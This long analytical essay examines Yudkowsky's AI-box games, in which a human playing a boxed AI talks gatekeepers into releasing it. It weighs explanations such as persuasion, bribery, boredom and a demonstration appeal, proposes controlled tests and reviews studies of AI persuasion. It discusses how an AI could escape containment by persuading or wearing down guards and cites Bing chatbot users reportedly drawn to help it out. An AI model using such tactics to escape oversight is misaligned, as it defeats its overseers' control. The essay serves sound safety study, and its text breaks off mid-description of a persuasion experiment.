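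Orne was looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. His colleague Thomas Menaker took away volunteers' watches and gave them about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. Menaker then added cards telling people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next, and they still carried on for several hours. They said afterwards that they had taken it for a test of endurance or something similar. The groups had only three or four people each, and Orne calls the work highly informal.

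Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that tell a subject what the experimenter hopes to find, including rumours, the laboratory and the procedure itself. He and Karl Scheibe tested the effect of such cues by having people sit for four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. Some had signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button, as if this were a study of sensory deprivation, in which researchers cut people off from sights and sounds. Ten others sat in the same room without the button and knew that they were only the comparison group. On 13 of 14 measures, the people with the panic button differed from the others in the direction Orne had predicted. He put the odds of getting an overall difference this large by chance at about one in a thousand.

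The AI-box game has strong cues of this kind. Yudkowsky called it an experiment, ran it himself and had told everyone which result he expected. However, Orne's volunteers helped because they wanted the study to work, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had publicly disagreed with him. They also couldn't ruin the experiment by refusing to release the AI, since a refusal would have been a valid result.

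Orne also suspected that cues work best when they aren't obvious. People who become fully aware of what the experimenter expects tend to try especially hard to be honest, which can push the results away from what the experimenter expects. No gatekeeper could have missed the purpose of this game. So Orne's theory gives little reason to expect a gatekeeper to release the AI just to oblige Yudkowsky. It better explains why McFadzean kept typing for around four hours when he had to do only two.

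More recent research finds the effect is usually small. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave people such cues. On average, the cues moved responses 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, but the shift in a new study could plausibly range from 0.46 away from it to 0.89 towards it.

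Suppose that people's readiness to release the AI follows a bell curve and that 5% of gatekeepers would release it without any cue. The average effect would raise that share to about 8%, the largest plausible effect would raise it to about 23%, and the strongest effect in the opposite direction would lower it to about 2%. Three releases in five games would require much more than the average effect.

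Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues found no effect in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025). In one experiment participants divided money with another person, in another they judged a moral dilemma, and in the third they did a task meant to change their attitudes towards a group. Some of the 2,254 participants were told what the study was meant to show. Those participants believed what they were told but behaved no differently. Like the gatekeepers, they took part online, but they hadn't spent hours talking to the person who wanted the result. The gatekeepers' situation was probably somewhere between theirs and that of Orne's volunteers.

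A gatekeeper's wish to cooperate would be very hard to detect in a transcript. Orne thought that people play the good subject largely without realising it, so a gatekeeper might sincerely describe himself as persuaded. Orne also had people who couldn't be hypnotised pretend that they were, and they fooled even well-trained hypnotists. Someone reading a log could similarly mistake cooperation for persuasion. Asking the players afterwards runs into what Orne calls a "pact of ignorance", in which the subject and the experimenter both want the session to count, so neither looks hard for a reason to discard it. Yudkowsky wanted a valid win, and a gatekeeper who had just lost would presumably rather credit a strong argument than his own wish to cooperate.

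### Curiosity, boredom and courtesy

Shulman played because he was curious about Yudkowsky's methods. A LessWrong commenter discussed a harder version in which the gatekeeper may destroy the AI at any moment. The commenter expected to lose only by being too curious about what the AI player would come up with next, especially if the stakes were affordable.

In that version, curiosity is dangerous because it keeps the gatekeeper listening. Curiosity explains less well why a gatekeeper in the ordinary game releases the AI. If he wants to hear more arguments, he has a reason to keep refusing, because the game ends when he releases it. For the same reason, releasing it won't show him what a freed AI would do.

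He might instead want to know what it is like to lose. Another commenter, who wanted to play as gatekeeper, expected to benefit from either result, particularly from losing, "but only if I genuinely try to win." SoundLogic similarly wanted to learn what could persuade him, and giving in on purpose would have taught him nothing about that.

Boredom and discomfort can give a gatekeeper a reason to concede just to end the conversation. One reader of Datawitch's account had won easily as gatekeeper against a friend, but wouldn't play a determined stranger. This reader could think of at least three tactics, all within the rules, that might make losing seem better than paying attention for nearly two more hours. They expected to hold out much longer to prevent a real catastrophe than for "$25 and some internet points."

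There is little sign that anyone has won this way. Commenters on pinkgothic's post discussed a published log in which the AI player used a tactic that pinkgothic thought would almost certainly annoy the gatekeeper. One commenter believed the tactic had won once, but someone who was apparently the player said it hadn't. Datawitch confirmed that Ra had not used a similar trick that relied on disgust.

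The overtime is strong evidence against boredom in McFadzean's case, since he could have left with his $20 at any point during it. Boredom can explain a release during the compulsory period, when giving in is the only quick way out. After that, it can explain one only in combination with courtesy, for example if McFadzean felt that walking out on someone who had argued with him for so long would be rude, or that so much effort deserved a reward. Courtesy may well have contributed, but he could have typed that it was late and ended the session politely, keeping his $20 and avoiding a public defeat.

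Boredom and curiosity should be easier to see in a log than the wish to be a good subject. A bored gatekeeper would send shorter replies at longer intervals and ask how much time was left. A curious one might step out of character to ask about the AI player's methods. In either case, the release would probably not come right after any particular argument.

### Bribes, deals and lies

Almost as soon as the protocol appeared, Michael Wiik suggested to Yudkowsky that the AI player could cheat, with his agreement to the rules as his first lie. Yudkowsky replied that the AI player can't win by cheating unless the gatekeeper consents to announce a win, and that getting this consent "shows something in itself."

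The protocol requires the gatekeeper to announce a release and the AI player to announce a refusal, so each result is reported by the player who lost, who has no obvious reason to make it up. This protects well against one dishonest player but not against two who have made a deal, and nobody else could check because Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret.

The significance of a gatekeeper's consent depends on what he agreed to. Suppose Yudkowsky had secretly offered McFadzean $100. By accepting, McFadzean would have shown that he could be bribed, and a real AI might also find something to offer its guard. But he would have sold only an announcement that he had let the AI out, which is worth much less than the actual release of a dangerous machine.

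A commenter on Datawitch's account made this point in 2024, in a list of ways to stage a release. The AI player might bribe the gatekeeper to say that he had let the AI out. Or the gatekeeper might decide that news of a release would do enough good to outweigh the damage to his reputation for being strong-minded, which is the demonstration appeal. Or he might really release the AI for a bribe, but accept it only because the release would have no consequence except that people heard he had lost. The commenter concluded that, under the secrecy rule, a gatekeeper's word is rather weak evidence that he let the AI out.

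Yudkowsky could have bribed the gatekeepers cheaply. In the first two games, he had to pay the gatekeeper $10 or $20 for refusing, so he could have bought a release for slightly more. In the later games, he could have promised to return the gatekeeper's stake.

Yudkowsky's two defeats, which *AI-Box Experiment* quotes him admitting, are hard to reconcile with a habit of bribery. Under such a deal, Wallace and D. Alex could have kept their thousands of dollars and done him a favour. He may have made the offer and been refused, but then both gatekeepers knew he had tried to cheat. Yet Wallace, who had beaten him and owed him nothing, publicly vouched for his conduct in 2008. Yudkowsky could still have made deals only with the three gatekeepers who released him, so the defeats don't completely rule out bribery in those games.

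In that case, Russell, McFadzean and Shulman have all kept the secret. None of them is known to have confessed, although two of the games took place more than 24 years ago and Shulman's at least 18. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely people are to confess. If each man had a 1% chance of confessing in any year, there would be about an even chance that all three had stayed silent until now. Honest players have nothing to confess, so the silence would favour honesty by a likelihood ratio of only about 2. With a 5% chance each year, the ratio would be about 30.

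A commenter in the LessWrong thread *about the ai box experiment* dismissed the idea that Yudkowsky had used real-world leverage, because the rules forbade it and the commenter expected the trick to come out eventually, after suitable precautions against "vengeance from Eliezer." The first reason is weak, because a rule doesn't stop someone willing to break it. The second is a good reason to doubt that he used threats, since a threatened gatekeeper would have a grievance. It is a weaker reason to doubt bribes, because a gatekeeper who took money would be exposing himself too.

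The number of people who have reported releases since 2002 is weak evidence against lying, because each pair of players could have lied separately, with only one secret to keep and no need for an implausibly large conspiracy. In the comments on a game that Tuxedage lost, one reader told a player that a lie about the experience seemed likelier than a true report. The reader saw a motive to lie, since the player apparently thought it important to convince people that gatekeepers can fail, and also thought it rather improbable that a human could persuade a well-motivated opponent. The conclusion depends almost entirely on that last judgement, which is the point in dispute. Lying is also less plausible in the game with SoundLogic, where a stranger and the person who read the log would both have had to join in or be fooled.

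A transcript would reveal a bribe only if the players had discussed it in the chat. They could have agreed on it by telephone beforehand and then acted out the conversation. pinkgothic published the players' private messages as well as the main conversation, which leaves one fewer place to hide a deal, but part of the log is reconstructed from memory. The players' mistakes are still mild evidence that the log is genuine. Two people faking a win would probably not have had the AI player fumble the main argument near the start, or had the gatekeeper give in two minutes after he could have claimed victory.

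## Which explanations would make the result uninformative about AI

If Yudkowsky had bribed McFadzean, the announcement of July 2002 would be worthless as evidence about AI. It would still prove that a man who could imagine nothing that would make him release the AI ended up announcing that he had released it. Whether an explanation makes the result uninformative therefore depends on which claim we want the result to support. People who argue about the games tend to run four claims together:

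1. Someone who has made the impossibility claim can end up announcing a release.
2. Failing to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists.
3. A skilled human can talk a committed guard round.
4. A far more capable AI could get past real guards.

Yudkowsky wrote the AI player's rules to reflect a strong form of claim 4, and the gatekeeper's rules to reflect his opponents' claim that they can't imagine being persuaded. Both claims can be true, since an AI might do something that nobody can imagine it doing. A release bears directly on the opponents' confidence but only indirectly on what a transhuman AI could do, because no such AI took part.

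### What each explanation leaves of the four claims

Claim 1 holds under every explanation, because the announcements are public. In *about the ai box experiment*, a LessWrong post from 2011, Timwi argued that the games establish nothing stronger than this claim. Timwi suggested that Yudkowsky could have threatened to hire a killer, or to call Timwi's friends and accuse Timwi of rape, and said that losing a few dollars and posting a short message would be better than risking that. An AI in a box can't do either. Someone replied that the rules forbid such threats, and Timwi answered that nothing about the chat could be rationally convincing until people could see it. The threats are far-fetched, but a bribe could also have produced the message.

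Even claim 1 surprised people. One LessWrong commenter remembered hearing about the games before Yudkowsky had played any, and being highly confident that nobody would let him out and give up money.

Claim 2 is about how well people search for arguments. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a persuasive argument exists, then tries to think of one and can't. If people miss such arguments 90% of the time when they exist, his estimate should drop to about 47%. If they miss them only 10% of the time, it should drop to about 9%. When a gatekeeper could think of no persuasive argument and then met one that moved him, that is one known miss. It counts even if the argument was bad or wasn't about AI, so the demonstration appeal would count too. We hardly need the games to support Claim 2, though, since most people can remember changing their minds for a reason they hadn't thought of.

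Claim 3 requires more, because the guard has to be committed and the talking has to be what changes his mind. The usual argument moves from there to claim 4 in one short step. Oscar Cunningham, replying to Timwi, reasoned that since Yudkowsky had managed it, things smarter than Yudkowsky could too. Timwi's post had tried to counter this step by arguing that humans are "transcats", much cleverer than cats, yet nobody can take over a cat's mind through a terminal that carries only cat communication. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because cats have hardly any language to send through a terminal, while the AI and its guard would share one.

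Cunningham's step has a different gap. It works if Yudkowsky won through a skill that increases with intelligence. But a smarter AI would be no better placed to make the demonstration appeal, and an AI player doesn't need to be smart to win against a gatekeeper who is playing along.

The table takes each explanation in turn as the only cause of a release.

| Cause of the release | Claim 1: he can end up announcing a release | Claim 2: failing to imagine an argument is poor evidence | Claim 3: a human can talk a committed guard round | Claim 4: an AI could get past real guards |
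|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real persuasion | Supported: he announced what he had decided | Supported: an argument he hadn't imagined moved him | Supported: one success is enough to show that it can happen | Some support: a better persuader should do at least as well, but real guards may have better safeguards |
| Sympathetic players | Supported: his sympathies don't undo the announcement | Supported, unless he wanted to free the AI from the start | Supported only for guards with similar beliefs | Some support, if the people guarding a real AI share those beliefs |
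| Small stakes | Supported: the announcement was cheap, but he made it | Weak support: he may have stopped caring without meeting a new argument | Weak support: he was hardly committed | Depends on how strongly real guards feel the danger |
| Demonstration appeal | Supported: the announcement was the whole aim | Supported: he hadn't foreseen this reason | Partial support: Yudkowsky changed his mind, but about a harmless act | Almost no support: the appeal works only if there is no AI |
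| Cooperative play or false report | Supported, even if the announcement was untrue | No support: no argument for release moved him | No support: he wasn't holding out, or never released the AI | No support from cooperative play, since a real guard isn't playing a game; a little from a bribe, which a real AI might also offer |

Only the explanations in the last two rows come close to making the releases uninformative about AI. Sympathy and small stakes, the usual reasons given for dismissing the games, weaken claim 3 more than claim 4.

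### How an unrelated cause dilutes the evidence

A LessWrong commenter criticised the game's design using an extreme case, an experiment with no gatekeeper or AI player in which a coin flip decides whether the AI gets out. The chance of release is the same whether or not boxes can hold a real AI, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and we learn nothing about AI from the result.

Timwi described a way of playing the real game that would be just as uninformative. Since the AI player can supply a cure for cancer by typing that he has, he could also type that he is supplying a text that fires exactly the right neurons in the gatekeeper's brain to convince him he must let the AI out. A gatekeeper who conceded at that point would be assuming the answer to the question the game was meant to test. Cunningham replied that the AI player should be allowed to supply only what both players agree a real AI could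 provide. A gatekeeper who makes the impossibility claim doesn't agree that such a text could exist, so the AI player has to actually persuade him.

In the real games, nobody knows what caused the release. We therefore need to know how much we can learn from a release when persuasion is only one possible cause.

These games can be evidence for claim 4 even though no AI took part. If an AI could talk its way past real guards, people are probably fairly easy to persuade, and a skilled human should succeed more often too. Suppose that in each game, Yudkowsky's persuasion produces a release with probability 0.3 if claim 4 is true and 0.1 if it is false. If nothing else can produce a release, the likelihood ratio for a release is 3, and a reader who began at 50% on claim 4 should move to 75% after seeing one.

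Now add a cause unrelated to AI, such as a wish to oblige the experimenter. Let it produce a release with probability 0.4 whether or not claim 4 is true, and independently of the persuasion. The AI stays in the box only if both causes fail:

- If claim 4 is true, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the chance of a release is 0.58.
- If claim 4 is false, both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the chance of a release is 0.46.

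The ratio drops to 0.58/0.46, or about 1.26, and the reader's estimate rises only from 50% to 56%. If the unrelated cause has a probability of 0.9, the chances are 0.93 and 0.91, so the ratio is 1.02 and the reader has almost no reason to change the estimate.

| Probability of the unrelated cause | Chance of release if claim 4 is true | Chance of release if claim 4 is false | Ratio for one release | Ratio for three releases and two refusals |
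|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.65 |

All the inputs are invented, and nobody has measured anything like them, but they illustrate how an unrelated cause can greatly weaken the evidence even if it fails more often than it works. With a 0.4 probability of working, the cause cuts the shift in the reader's belief from 25 percentage points to 6.

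The last column treats the five games as independent and alike. Releases become weaker evidence as the unrelated cause becomes more common, but refusals don't. A refusal means that both the persuasion and the unrelated cause failed, and the unrelated cause is equally likely to fail whether or not claim 4 is true. The ratio for a refusal is therefore 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, however common that cause is. On these numbers, someone who thinks that a common and irrelevant cause produced the releases should count the five games as mild evidence against claim 4 rather than as neutral.

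He would also have to explain why two gatekeepers refused. If the unrelated cause worked 90% of the time in every game, the chance of two or more refusals in five would be only about 4% to 7%. A cause mostly confined to the first three games, such as indifference to the money, avoids this difficulty.

How much the result should change a reader's mind also depends on what he already believed. Datawitch was already certain that a real superintelligence could break out, and thought that even a win over Ra would have been little evidence about holding out against one. For someone that confident, even a ratio of 16 makes no visible difference.

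### Which causes would carry over

The calculation assumed that the second cause had nothing to do with whether real guards can hold out. Several of the rival explanations break that assumption, because the cause they propose would also affect people guarding a real AI.

Suppose the second cause is sympathy for a confined mind. If sympathy could lead real guards to release an AI, it should be more common in a world where claim 4 is true. Suppose it produces a release with probability 0.5 in that world and 0.3 in the other. The overall chances of a release become 0.65 and 0.37, a ratio of about 1.76. Sympathy is roughly as common here as the unrelated cause was at 0.4, but it weakens the evidence much less.

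Real guards may well sympathise. The people who guard an advanced AI will probably come from the organisation that built it and will have thought about AI for years, so in that respect they will be more like SL4 subscribers than like the general public. The selection explanation is a good reason not to generalise from McFadzean to the public, but the public won't be guarding the AI. Ordinary users may be susceptible too. A later commenter on *Shut up and do the impossible!* wrote that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was trying to manipulate people into hacking it out, and that it was inept at this but still made some of them want to try. This is one person's impression, and those users had no duty to keep the AI contained, but their sympathy was for an actual AI.

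Real guards could also be weakly committed if the danger feels abstract to them. Their commitment may also fade because, as Datawitch pointed out, they would have to hold out more or less forever, as a full-time job.

People may also let an AI out without being persuaded. Datawitch noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had given their AIs free internet access within a few months of launching them. One contributor to the discussion thread *What predictions from theoretical AI safety research have* lists among the field's predictions that people will choose to let the AI out of the box. If they do so for convenience, boxing fails as a safety plan even though the AI persuaded no one. Releases caused by indifference are better evidence for this kind of failure than for claim 4 as people usually imagine it, in which a brilliant AI wears down a determined guard.

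The demonstration appeal is harder to judge because whether it seems to carry over to a real guard depends on how broadly we describe it. The gatekeeper learned that announcing a harmless release would warn the public, and this works only if the AI is unreal. We could also say more broadly that he met a consideration he hadn't foreseen, which could certainly happen to a real guard. But nearly any cause will seem to carry over if we describe it broadly enough. Even the coin in the imaginary experiment produces an outcome that the guard didn't foresee.

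A fairer test is to ask whether the gatekeeper would still have released the AI without the feature that sets the experiment apart from real guarding. If McFadzean gave in to the demonstration appeal, he would presumably have refused if something dangerous had been in the box. His decision to release the AI would then be good evidence for claim 2, that he couldn't foresee every argument, but almost no evidence for claim 4.

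The same test applies to the rule that the gatekeeper must stay engaged. A LessWrong critic objected that this rule lets an AI player win by abusing the gatekeeper until he can't bear to continue, or by overwhelming him with long arguments that he would need time or outside help to check. A real guard could leave the room. Yudkowsky lets the gatekeeper demand that the AI answer "advice" from imaginary friends, but doesn't let him talk to real ones. So a release caused by this kind of pressure would be weak evidence of what a guard who works short shifts and can consult colleagues would do. The objection applies less to McFadzean's release, because he could have left at any time during roughly the last two hours.

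Claim 4 is also about several real guards, but the game has only one, with sole authority. Another commenter wrote that nobody who takes security seriously would call that competent. The commenter's minimum was several people present at every conversation, with many of them having to agree to a release. The replies were scornful. One compared the proposal to raising a five-inch fence by half an inch. Another suggested that an AI could turn the guards against each other by threatening to punish all of them except the one who frees it. Neither reply is based on evidence from the games, which never had more than one guard.

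The game also leaves out guards who are easier to get past than McFadzean. Yudkowsky says that if security were lax enough, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor who has a mobile phone, but he excludes this from the test. Real security could be stronger or weaker than what he simulated, and we can't infer from the releases which to expect.

### How often a guard has to fail

Claim 4 doesn't require an AI to succeed often. One LessWrong commenter argued that a box is only as secure as its weakest part. If an AI has a 1% chance of talking its guard into switching off the other safeguards, no improvement to those safeguards can make the box more than 99% secure.

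A gatekeeper, apparently Shulman, replied that other measures can make an escape attempt less likely. A prisoner who faces execution for a failed escape won't usually try one with a 1% chance of success, and people might design an AI that wouldn't take that gamble either. The first commenter countered that prisoners do try when their situation is bad enough, because the gamble only has to be their best option, and cited a man who had escaped from a North Korean camp. The reply was that you should then try to make the alternative to escaping fairly good.

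Both are partly right, since the first commenter's limit applies to each attempt and Shulman's remedy reduces the number of attempts. But the remedy works only if the AI responds to incentives as its designers expect, and people propose boxes partly because they aren't sure it will.

A mixed record like Yudkowsky's looks worrying if even a small chance of failure matters. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* reads it this way, noting that the human won some of the AI-box games but that this was not "a robust enough method". That lesson is reasonable if whatever caused the releases would also apply with a real AI. If the three gatekeepers were only obliging Yudkowsky, the record doesn't measure how robust human guards are.

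The inference from a human persuader to an AI has become easier to defend since 2002. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 414*, Clark describes an experiment in which a language model was better than humans at leading people to right or wrong answers. This supports the view that an AI can out-persuade a person, but the people in the experiment were choosing answers to questions, whereas a gatekeeper has already resolved not to release the AI.

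### The significance argument

A LessWrong commenter defended the result as statistically significant, arguing that if gatekeepers fail at some low rate, such as 1%, Yudkowsky's record is very unlikely to be luck.

If each game had a 1% chance of ending in release, the chance of at least three releases in five games would be about 1 in 100,000. Exactly three releases can occur in ten ways, each with a probability of 0.01³ × 0.99², and the chance of four or five releases adds very little. Yudkowsky's decision to stop after his second defeat doesn't weaken the result. If he had always planned to stop there, the chance of getting three releases first would be even smaller, about 1 in 250,000.

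If the games were independent and equally hard, the record therefore rules out a 1% rate, but it leaves a wide range of rates possible. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. Three or more releases would have just under a 1% chance at a 10% rate and about a 6% chance at a 20% rate, and the latter is not significant by the usual standard. It is also unclear what the rate would describe, because one man played the AI in all five games while his opponents and the stakes changed.

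The larger problem is that a significance test of this kind can only rule out luck, and nobody who doubts the games thinks that the gatekeepers let the AI out at random. Bribery, boredom, the demonstration appeal and brilliant persuasion would all raise the release rate above 1%, so rejecting that rate doesn't favour any one of them over the others.

The same commenter argued more convincingly that the experiment is stronger evidence than an ordinary anecdote because Yudkowsky announced it before anyone knew the result. People usually tell a story because it turned out to be striking, so we hear about the one success and never about the failures. An advance announcement prevents that, and Yudkowsky recommends publishing both the agreement to play and the size of the handicap beforehand. The protection is much weaker for the last three games, which he left off his page, although he later reported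 both defeats. The commenter also claimed only that the games demonstrate a "reasonable possibility, not high probability", which is about as much support as five games could give claim 3.

### Anecdotes and low priors

Having labelled the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", Yudkowsky leaves it to each reader's philosophy of science to decide whether anecdotes are better than nothing.

One LessWrong critic called the games junk science, describing them as unrecorded, unverified role-playing without witnesses. The critic said that people should change their views about as much as they would after watching a show by Derren Brown, a stage mentalist who appears to control people's minds. According to the critic, Brown has some of the skills he claims, but it is hard to reassure a television audience that his volunteers aren't stooges.

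The comparison is apt, and even the person arguing with the critic said so. In both cases the audience sees an astonishing outcome and has to trust the performer about how it came about. The comparison fits the volunteers less well, because Brown's viewers know nothing about the people on stage, while Yudkowsky's first two gatekeepers had publicly argued the other side. Still, a reader who knows them only through Yudkowsky's account may be reasoning in a circle. According to another sceptic, people who already respect Yudkowsky assume that anyone who plays against him is intelligent and rational, and then take his victories over such impressive opponents as a reason to respect him.

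The critic's opponents accepted that the games prove little, but argued that weak evidence can still matter when it is surprising. Before the first game, hardly anyone would have given Yudkowsky much chance of winning. The opponents appealed to the conservation of expected evidence, which says that your present confidence in a claim must equal the average of your confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely you think each result is. If you give a release a 2% chance, a refusal is 49 times as likely, so a release has to change your confidence 49 times as much as a refusal would. Anyone who was sure that the gatekeepers would refuse, and who would have taken a refusal as slight support for boxing, must therefore lose much more confidence in boxing after a release than they would have gained after a refusal.

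A surprising result doesn't by itself determine which explanation becomes more likely. Garret wrote in the comments on *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he would "defy the data". He imagined Yudkowsky sending the gatekeeper $500 and promising another $500 for announcing a release. He considered this by far the most likely explanation from a strictly Bayesian point of view, which updates probabilities on the evidence.

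Garret and the critic's opponents could both be right, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before the game you gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that Yudkowsky would persuade the gatekeeper and a 1 in 100 chance that the two would collude, and you thought nothing else could lead to a release. After the announcement, collusion has a probability of about 91% and persuasion about 9%. Collusion is the best explanation, as Garret thought, but persuasion is about 90 times as probable as it was before, so the announcement is still substantial evidence for it. Someone who knew Yudkowsky well enough to put collusion at 1 in 10,000 would instead give persuasion a probability of about 91% after the same announcement.

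The two readers disagree about Yudkowsky's honesty, and the announcement can't settle that. A transcript might not settle it either. When Timwi insisted on seeing the chat, one reply pointed out that Yudkowsky could hand over a fake log. If Timwi's priors were low enough, it wasn't clear what could be convincing short of running the experiment in front of Timwi.

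## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

Yudkowsky's opponents and the stakes changed between his first game and his last, so his five results can't separate the possible causes. A new series of games could if the organisers changed one feature at a time and randomly chose which games got the change.

| Suspected cause | Change to the game | Result if this cause produced the releases | Result if persuasion inside the fiction produced them |
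|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic players | Recruit gatekeepers at random from outside the community | Far fewer releases | About as many releases |
| Small stakes | Assign stakes by lot, with a large real loss for release in one group | Releases almost only where little is at stake | A modest fall at most |
| Demonstration appeal | Ban out-of-character appeals, with a trusted reader who reports only whether the AI player kept to the ban | Releases stop, or the reader reports breaches | Releases continue and the reader reports no breaches |
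| Demonstration appeal | Leave the results unpublished | Far fewer releases | No change |
| Cooperative play | In half the games, use an AI player who asks for release once and then only makes conversation | Similar numbers of releases in both halves | Releases only where the AI player argues |
| False reports | Pair strangers by lot just before the game, and have the organisers read the chat and hold the money | Releases stop | Releases continue |

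### Making the tests fair

Outsiders may see no harm in releasing the AI, so the organisers should first explain why a release could be a disaster, and then accept only those who say nothing could make them agree to one. They also need a comparison group of insiders who face the same AI players. If the outsiders gave in more often than the insiders, the result would be the opposite of what the selection explanation predicts.

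Few people recruited at random could afford to lose $5,000. The organisers could hand over the money at the start and take it back after a release, although people may care less about money they have only just received. Large stakes also cost less where wages are low, as in the Nairobi experiment. Yudkowsky's suggestion of an even-money bet would also help. The organisers could form four groups by varying whether the sum is large or small and whether gatekeepers risk their own money or forgo a payment. This would separate the effect of the sum's size from the effect of the fear of losing it. They should pay the AI player a fixed fee and not tell him the stakes, so that only the gatekeeper's incentives vary.

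The ban on out-of-character appeals needs clear wording, because the real-world considerations rule can be read as either allowing or forbidding them. A reader who answers only yes or no would preserve the secrecy Yudkowsky wanted. Leotal did much the same job for Tuxedage's game with SoundLogic. One variant on Yudkowsky's page also has a third-party judge listen to the chat and decide whether the AI has tricked the gatekeeper into accepting a gift it could use to escape.

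A gatekeeper might still think of the demonstration's value himself, which would leave the reader nothing to report. Only withholding the results removes that motive, but if the organisers published nothing, nobody would learn anything from the test. They could instead publish named results for half the games and only a combined total for the rest, and tell each gatekeeper beforehand which half he was in. A gatekeeper who wanted to warn the world could still add one release to the total, but that would be a much weaker warning than a release published under his name. If gatekeepers still released the AI under the ban, but less often when their results were anonymous, the most likely reason would be that they were thinking of the demonstration's value themselves.

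### Finney's interview and other variants

In July 2002, Finney proposed a public interview to check a gatekeeper's commitment before the game. Third parties would suggest further reasons for keeping the AI in, and if they published the conversation, readers could see how firm the gatekeeper was. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and said he would be sure to suggest it the next time he set up a game. No such interview seems to have appeared for any of the three games that followed.

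Besides measuring commitment, the interview would give the gatekeeper better reasons to refuse and a public position to defend. If weak commitment caused the early releases, interviewed gatekeepers should therefore give in less often. But the interview would also make a release a better demonstration, which would give a gatekeeper who cared about AI risk more reason to accept the demonstration appeal. So the organisers would do best to combine the interview with the ban on out-of-character appeals.

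Sandberg instead suggested a scenario that gave the fictional guard more reason to keep the AI in. He also proposed adding an audience, or using a committee of gatekeepers who sit together while the AI talks to them through a computer link.

On his page, Yudkowsky also describes several versions with a committee of gatekeepers. In one, all or a majority of them must agree to release the AI. In another, each member can physically free the AI but may do so only if they all act together. The AI can talk secretly to any member, who may report the conversation truthfully or falsely to the others. Yudkowsky said he didn't have time to run anything so complicated and left it to others.

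Suppose each of three gatekeepers would release the AI in 60% of games, independently of the others. The AI would get out in about 22% of games (0.6³) if release required unanimity, 65% if it required a majority, and 94% if any member could open the box alone. A committee that needs unanimity is thus much safer than a single guard, but one that lets any member release the AI is much less safe. Real members would influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide. We would learn more from committee games about how to guard a real AI than about why McFadzean gave in, although a unanimity rule would make it unlikely that one player's private curiosity could produce a release.

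### How many games it would take

Suppose gatekeepers release the AI in 60% of ordinary games, as Yudkowsky's did, and one of these changes cuts the rate to 20%. The usual formula for the number of games needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.6 − 0.2)² = 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.16 ≈ 19.6

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The second bracket measures how much results vary by chance within the two groups, and the last bracket is the size of the fall. By this formula, the organisers need about 20 games with the change and 20 without it. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when groups are this small, and an exact test would need somewhat under 30 games in each.

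Smaller effects are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall in the AI player's win rate from 60% to 40% would take about 95 games in each group. Most AI players also win less often than Yudkowsky did. If an AI player normally wins 20% of games, the organisers would need about 73 games in each group to detect a fall to 5%.

Testing all six changes in the table against one shared comparison group would take at least 140 games, or 280 hours of play at the two-hour minimum. That is far more than the 26 games credited to Corwin, so the organisers would need several AI players. Each should play equally often with and without each change, so that differences in skill don't distort the comparison.

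### What happens when AI tries to persuade strangers

Researchers have run much larger, related experiments in which language models try to persuade paid participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered each experiment, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

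In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were randomly assigned to talk to an AI or a human, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted about something neutral with an AI, whose role was much like that of the AI player in the table who only makes conversation.

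The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters by 4.6. The 56 debaters included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

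In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to a charity. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for that charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These participants had no loyalty to Yudkowsky's side and no public warning to issue, so selection and the demonstration appeal can't explain the results. A wish to please the researchers might explain some of them. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that the changes were still visible five to ten months later, which is hard to explain if people were merely giving the expected answer. But the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 by then, so the reply is strongest for the small part that lasted. The fading would matter less for a gatekeeper, who only has to give in once.

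The AI's lead seems to have come mostly from how much information it could deliver. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching. A person playing the AI has to type at human speed, so the box games may understate what a real AI could do in two hours. The finding also suggests that slowing down the text coming out of the box would be a simple precaution.

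### Paying people to resist, and warning them

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't pay participants to resist persuasion. Liu, Salvi and colleagues came closer in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) by paying people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. This is apparently the experiment that Clark described in his newsletter. Some of the 888 quiz takers worked alone, while the others chatted with a paid human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful."

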